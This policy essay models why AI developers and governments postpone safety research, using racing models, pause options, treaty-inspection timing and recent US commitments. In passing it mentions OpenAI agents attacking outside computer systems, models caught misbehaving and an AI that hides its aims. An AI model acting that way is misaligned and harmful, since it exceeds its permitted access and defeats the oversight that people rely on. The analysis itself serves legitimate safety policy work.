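The option that governments could adopt fastest is a pause in which all computing power goes to customers, but it makes the poorest use of the time. In Gan's model, learning falls to half its usual speed during such a pause. The AI Futures Project sees this option as a stopgap. It would like to reserve a share of computing power for safety research but thinks regulators would struggle to tell that research from capability research. Under its second option, companies would have to publish their safety work, so they would have little reason to use the safety share to get ahead of competitors. The project would start that share at about 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent only once the research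 seemed to be producing more safety than capability.

The project considers a risk limit the best option if governments can implement it well, because it slows companies only when that makes people safer. It also allows other responses, such as withdrawing a model that staff have caught misbehaving. But independent assessors have to exist first, and companies will press them for low risk estimates. The project also warns that a monthly limit may not reward long-term alignment research.

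In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each AI company, having companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of AI, and then coordinating with other governments. The Indian Express quotes his view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies use the time to advance alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, and he rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with fixed odds.

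In Gan's model, slowing AI can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. One version of the minimum shares raises it by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous AI model. The rule on older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the added time comes late, when the AI models are most dangerous. When research does work, the minimum shares lower the risk by 15 to 71 points across ten versions of Gan's model.

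One exception is an early pause, which lowers the risk by nearly 5 points even if nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This reduction depends on the assumption that going faster does not make each step riskier.

The table uses Gan's formula and excludes that benefit by holding computing power constant during a one-year pause at the start, so only what safety researchers learn can lower the risk. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in every row.

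| What a month of research achieves, compared with Gan's estimate | Chance of catastrophe after the pause |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% |
| Half as much | 57% |
| The same | 40% |
| Twice as much | 17% |

Current commitments do little to ensure that the research happens. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. But as Gan points out, the accord does not specify how much computing power should go to safety research.

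Lead time also matters during a pause. If a company starts building its research team only when a one-year pause begins, and learns nothing for the first six months, the chance of catastrophe is about 57 percent instead of 40 on the table's assumptions. The pause would have to last 18 months to bring the chance back to roughly 40 percent, but the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need only about a year to catch up.

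## Why companies and governments delay when delay is costly to all

A company can want the whole industry to do more about safety and still postpone its own share of the work. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and try to explain why.

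### What one actor loses by waiting

A company that postpones safety work bears only part of the added risk, because a catastrophe would also harm its competitors and the public. If it does the work, its competitors benefit without paying for it, and they may win its customers in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company can lose market share by delaying a release for more tests, and that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

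Suppose two developers, A and B, are each worth 100 unless there is a catastrophe, which would leave both worth nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and each developer can pay 7 for a safety programme that lowers it by 5 percentage points. A developer that invests while the other postpones also loses 3 in sales to its rival. These figures are invented. The table gives A's expected value first, then B's.

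| | B invests now | B postpones |
|---|---|---|
| A invests now | 83, 83 | 75, 88 |
| A postpones | 88, 75 | 80, 80 |

A gains 5 by postponing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both postpone and end up with 80, though they would have had 83 if neither had postponed.

Developer A gains 5 by delaying, because it saves 7 and takes sales worth 3 from developer B, while its own expected losses rise by 5. The two developers together lose 3, because B's expected losses also rise by 5 and A's extra sales are B's lost sales. If a catastrophe would also cost everyone else 10,000, the total cost of A's delay is 503, because the delay adds 500 to everyone else's expected losses.

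A penalty of more than 5 for postponing would make each developer invest. Developers worth more than 200 each would invest without one, because their own potential losses would be large enough.

Governments have the same problem with other countries, and another with voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A minister who funds AI safety early may likewise get no credit for preventing a disaster.

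### Racing for a prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

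If no team knows how capable anyone is, cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds x of risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, with n teams. The gain and the loss balance at:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, which means that differences in capability can matter twice as much as dropping all precautions.

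| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk here. But when capability matters much more and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is rarely a weak team that had to cut back on safety. Knowing rivals' capabilities also raises the risk, since a team that sees a close rival has a reason to drop precautions.

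*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

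Suppose safe AGI is worth 50 to the firm that builds it, each of two firms loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent whichever firm builds it first. If both race with equal chances, each expects 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 100 = −25. A firm that drops out expects −40, because its rival builds AGI anyway. Both would prefer that neither built it, since each would then get 0.

The number of firms also determines whether giving them more resources helps. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to make a catastrophe less likely, but when there are more, the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A subsidy or cheap computing power could therefore lower the risk in a market of two firms and raise it in a market of ten.

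Gan estimates the gap between private and shared incentives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His companies share the risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. A company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies and Gan's inputs, the required reduction in risk is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. If one rule set the pace for all three, a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough, because no company could gain on the others and the companies would count the full risk to all three. Competing companies therefore need a risk reduction 33 times as large to accept the same delay.

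In Gan's model, the common rule that suits the companies best would lengthen the race from 18 to 69 months and lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. If only one company adopts that pace, its rivals slow down somewhat, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about a company that goes first, finding that rivals should slow down in response to a convincing commitment, which can leave every firm better off. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize, and that rivals may even speed up if the prize is small.

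The multiple of 33 comes from the model's calibration, not from measurement. Gan chose κ so that the companies in the model would put half of their computing power into capability research, and the multiple falls to about 7 if the risk at full speed is 25 percent. He also holds safety effort fixed, so the model explains haste better than low safety budgets. When he makes safety research more productive, the companies race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. A funder who pays for research that the whole industry uses may therefore get less protection than a calculation with fixed AI timelines implies.

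Competition can also slow companies down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a company may hold back a product to learn from a rival's experience.

### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot react. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop AI until each decides to stop for good, and each can respond when the other stops. More development raises a firm's profits by some percentage and adds some hazard. Once the added hazard exceeds the percentage gain in profits, a firm wants to stop if its rival will too. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by that point. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, both may continue developing AI until disaster is certain. The same happens when each firm has little trust that the other is rational.

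Better monitoring can backfire at moderate levels of trust. A firm that expects to see its rival stop may wait for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops early.

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again while safety advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the top speed of AI development. Disaster is possible only while the best AI is ahead of safety. With a constant hazard λ whenever it is ahead, two equally capable firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if:

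λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose that when both advance at top speed, each firm's profits grow by 20 percent a year. If safety advances half as fast as AI could, both do better by going slowly once the hazard exceeds 10 percent a year. If postponed research means that safety advances only a quarter as fast, that threshold rises to 15 percent. Delaying safety work can therefore weaken companies' own interest in slowing down when they most need to.

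Firms may still race above that level. Over a middle range of hazards, racing and going slowly are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Going slowly is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models until release. Unlike real companies, the firms in this analysis cannot pay to make safety advance faster.

Information about a rival's progress can help or hurt safety, depending on whether the companies have agreed to go slowly. Without an agreement, a company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut testing. If they do have one, the same information can reassure both companies that neither is cheating. Early spending on outside evaluators is therefore worth more if someone is also working on an agreement that their findings could support.

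### Why agreements between countries get harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research. Each scores 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one advances in secret and the other never responds, the cheater scores 3.2 and the other scores 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes improving its AI and both score 1.0. Cheating offers no advantage once the chance of detection in time reaches 32 percent, because its expected score (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0) is then about 2.5, the same as for complying.

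The longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to detect cheating, because both countries keep adding computing power. At the start, the weaker country is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it has less and less to copy from a rival that has stopped. After a year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. As this time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to have the same chance of detecting a secret effort before the country catches up. After 18.9 months of pause, catching up would take 6.9 months, and the cost of inspection would equal everything the countries gain from the agreement.

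If inspection costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, but if it costs twice as much, neither country has a reason to sign. Verified safety research by both sides extends the original limit to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable. A proposed US–Chinese pause would last five years, so it would need either much cheaper inspection than Gan assumes or limits on new computing power to stop the catch-up time from shrinking.

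Gan says that no evidence shows how much countries value survival and control, so the month counts are only illustrations. The mechanism is more believable than the dates, and it gives governments a reason to fund inspection research before they need it. A country that waits until negotiations start will be trying to agree on a pause while inspection tools are still expensive.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

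Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups behave when they have to pay to avoid a shared catastrophe in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute 10 chips that cost €0.10 each and 10 that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Members could discuss targets through proposals and nonbinding pledges.

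Twenty groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and 18 of them reached it. For the other 20, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Sixteen of these groups contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, and it was very likely for the other four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

When the threshold is known and the group is one chip short, contributing that chip saves its owner €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, another chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the chip's owner, who also gets the €0.05 payment, for a total of €0.20. An expensive chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the whole group, so each member has the same reason to hold back as each developer in the two-company example.

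With these payoffs, a player gains by buying an expensive chip if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested several ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), and groups did far better when the range was narrow.

AI developers are in a worse position than the students in some ways. Nobody can place the dangerous level of capability, or the amount of safety work it requires, within a range as narrow as 100 to 200. Students who didn't contribute gained only the money they kept, whereas an AI company that spends less on safety can also win a rival's customers. On the other hand, there are few leading AI companies, and they can watch each other and adjust over years. Safety work also makes some products easier to sell. A catastrophe could also kill the people making the decision, whereas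 the students could lose only €15 each.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests the pressure of a race more directly. It found that players take more risks when they are behind, but this result comes from exploratory analysis, and each player faced the danger separately. Neither study combines a race with a shared catastrophe, so it is hard to say how much worse the two would be together.

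The experiments suggest that groups cooperate more when they learn where a threshold lies than when they learn how bad it would be to cross it. This is another reason to pay for early testing, provided the tests can sufficiently narrow the range where the threshold might lie. A law can also set a known threshold where none exists naturally, such as a limit on training compute, but companies will respect it only if crossing it carries a heavy penalty.

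### Does safety work replace effort that would come anyway?

Some people who fund or do safety work worry that it changes less than it seems to. A company already pays for safety work that protects its brand and keeps it out of court. If outsiders provide that work, the company can spend the money on capability research instead. Visible accidents also lead companies and governments to put more effort into safety, so preventing small accidents may also prevent that response. Some conclude that companies should hold back certain methods of controlling AI until models are dangerous enough to need them, and that donors should pay for political advocacy and research on verifying treaties.

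Recent events give this argument some support. OpenAI's safety work grew faster after its agents attacked outside computer systems in July.

But work done now adds protection before a later response would arrive. Suppose a programme lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, and an accident would have led companies to do 70 percent of the same work a year later. The programme still adds the full point of protection during that year and 0.3 of a point afterwards. If the threshold arrives within the year, others would not have provided any of that protection in time. The delay formula can allow for this by counting only the part of Δq that others would not have provided by each date.

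The argument also depends on accidents being visible and small enough to recover from. A system that hides its aims may cause no warning accident at all. Letting accidents happen by holding back safeguards means someone gets hurt, and the first serious accident may be too large to learn from. Laboratory tests that demonstrate a danger avoid much of this problem, because they can alarm people without harming anyone. The worry is strongest for work that a company would soon have done for its own customers, and a funder can reasonably leave that work to the company.

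### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack into systems
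- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix problems
- have an independent outsider assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results

The companies will also meet to set standards, but none of the commitments has a deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

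Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal way to enforce it. In the two-company example, a promise like this leads to earlier investment only if a company would lose more than 5 in reputation by breaking it. The audits need not be public, so customers and rivals may never find out who broke it.

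The accord doesn't require companies to devote more of their computing power to safety or to keep to a common pace. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, since each company gains as much from speed as before. In his model, raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If they also kept to a common pace, the risk would be about 4 percent.

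The accord could still affect timing somewhat. Audit teams and board committees take months to set up, and a company that already has them can comply with a later law sooner. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A company that ignores them might then have a weaker defence in court. The accord deserves little credit for OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators, which Altman had promised before the signing.

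### Duties that bind

State laws already impose some duties, and Congress has considered stronger ones.

| Measure | Main duties | Penalty | Effect on the timing of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | None | Earlier if a company values its reputation or expects a law |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | Planning and risk assessment have to come before release |
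| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Companies need people ready to detect and report incidents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025 | Developers take part in federal testing before they release an advanced model | At least $1 million a day | Late preparation for the tests delays the product |

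The state laws force companies to write down their plans and follow them, which makes it harder to abandon a safeguard quietly. But each company largely decides what its own framework promises, so the laws do little to make companies start expensive work sooner. The fines are also small relative to company spending. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 works out to about $1 million every half hour.

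Making tests a condition of release is much stronger. A company that prepares late then sells late, so it bears more of the cost of its own delay, and its rivals have to meet the same condition. But the government's testers also need to be ready, or the rule will hold back safe products along with dangerous ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that large companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies can have a better reason to ask for common rules, because the rules would relieve the pressure on all of them to cut corners.

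The administration has preferred to use existing law. In June it ordered a voluntary review of models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027. Baker Botts reports that the task force is considering how liability laws could apply to AI companies, and that Ferguson has opened an investigation into several of them. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents they could afford to pay for. It gives them much less added reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt or destroy the company, because a court can't take more than the company has.

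According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, a White House framework that has been proposed but not enacted would also override state AI laws. Even the possibility can delay safety work, because a company that expects Congress to cancel a state requirement has a reason to put off the cost of complying. Companies in Europe that waited to comply similarly benefited when legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.
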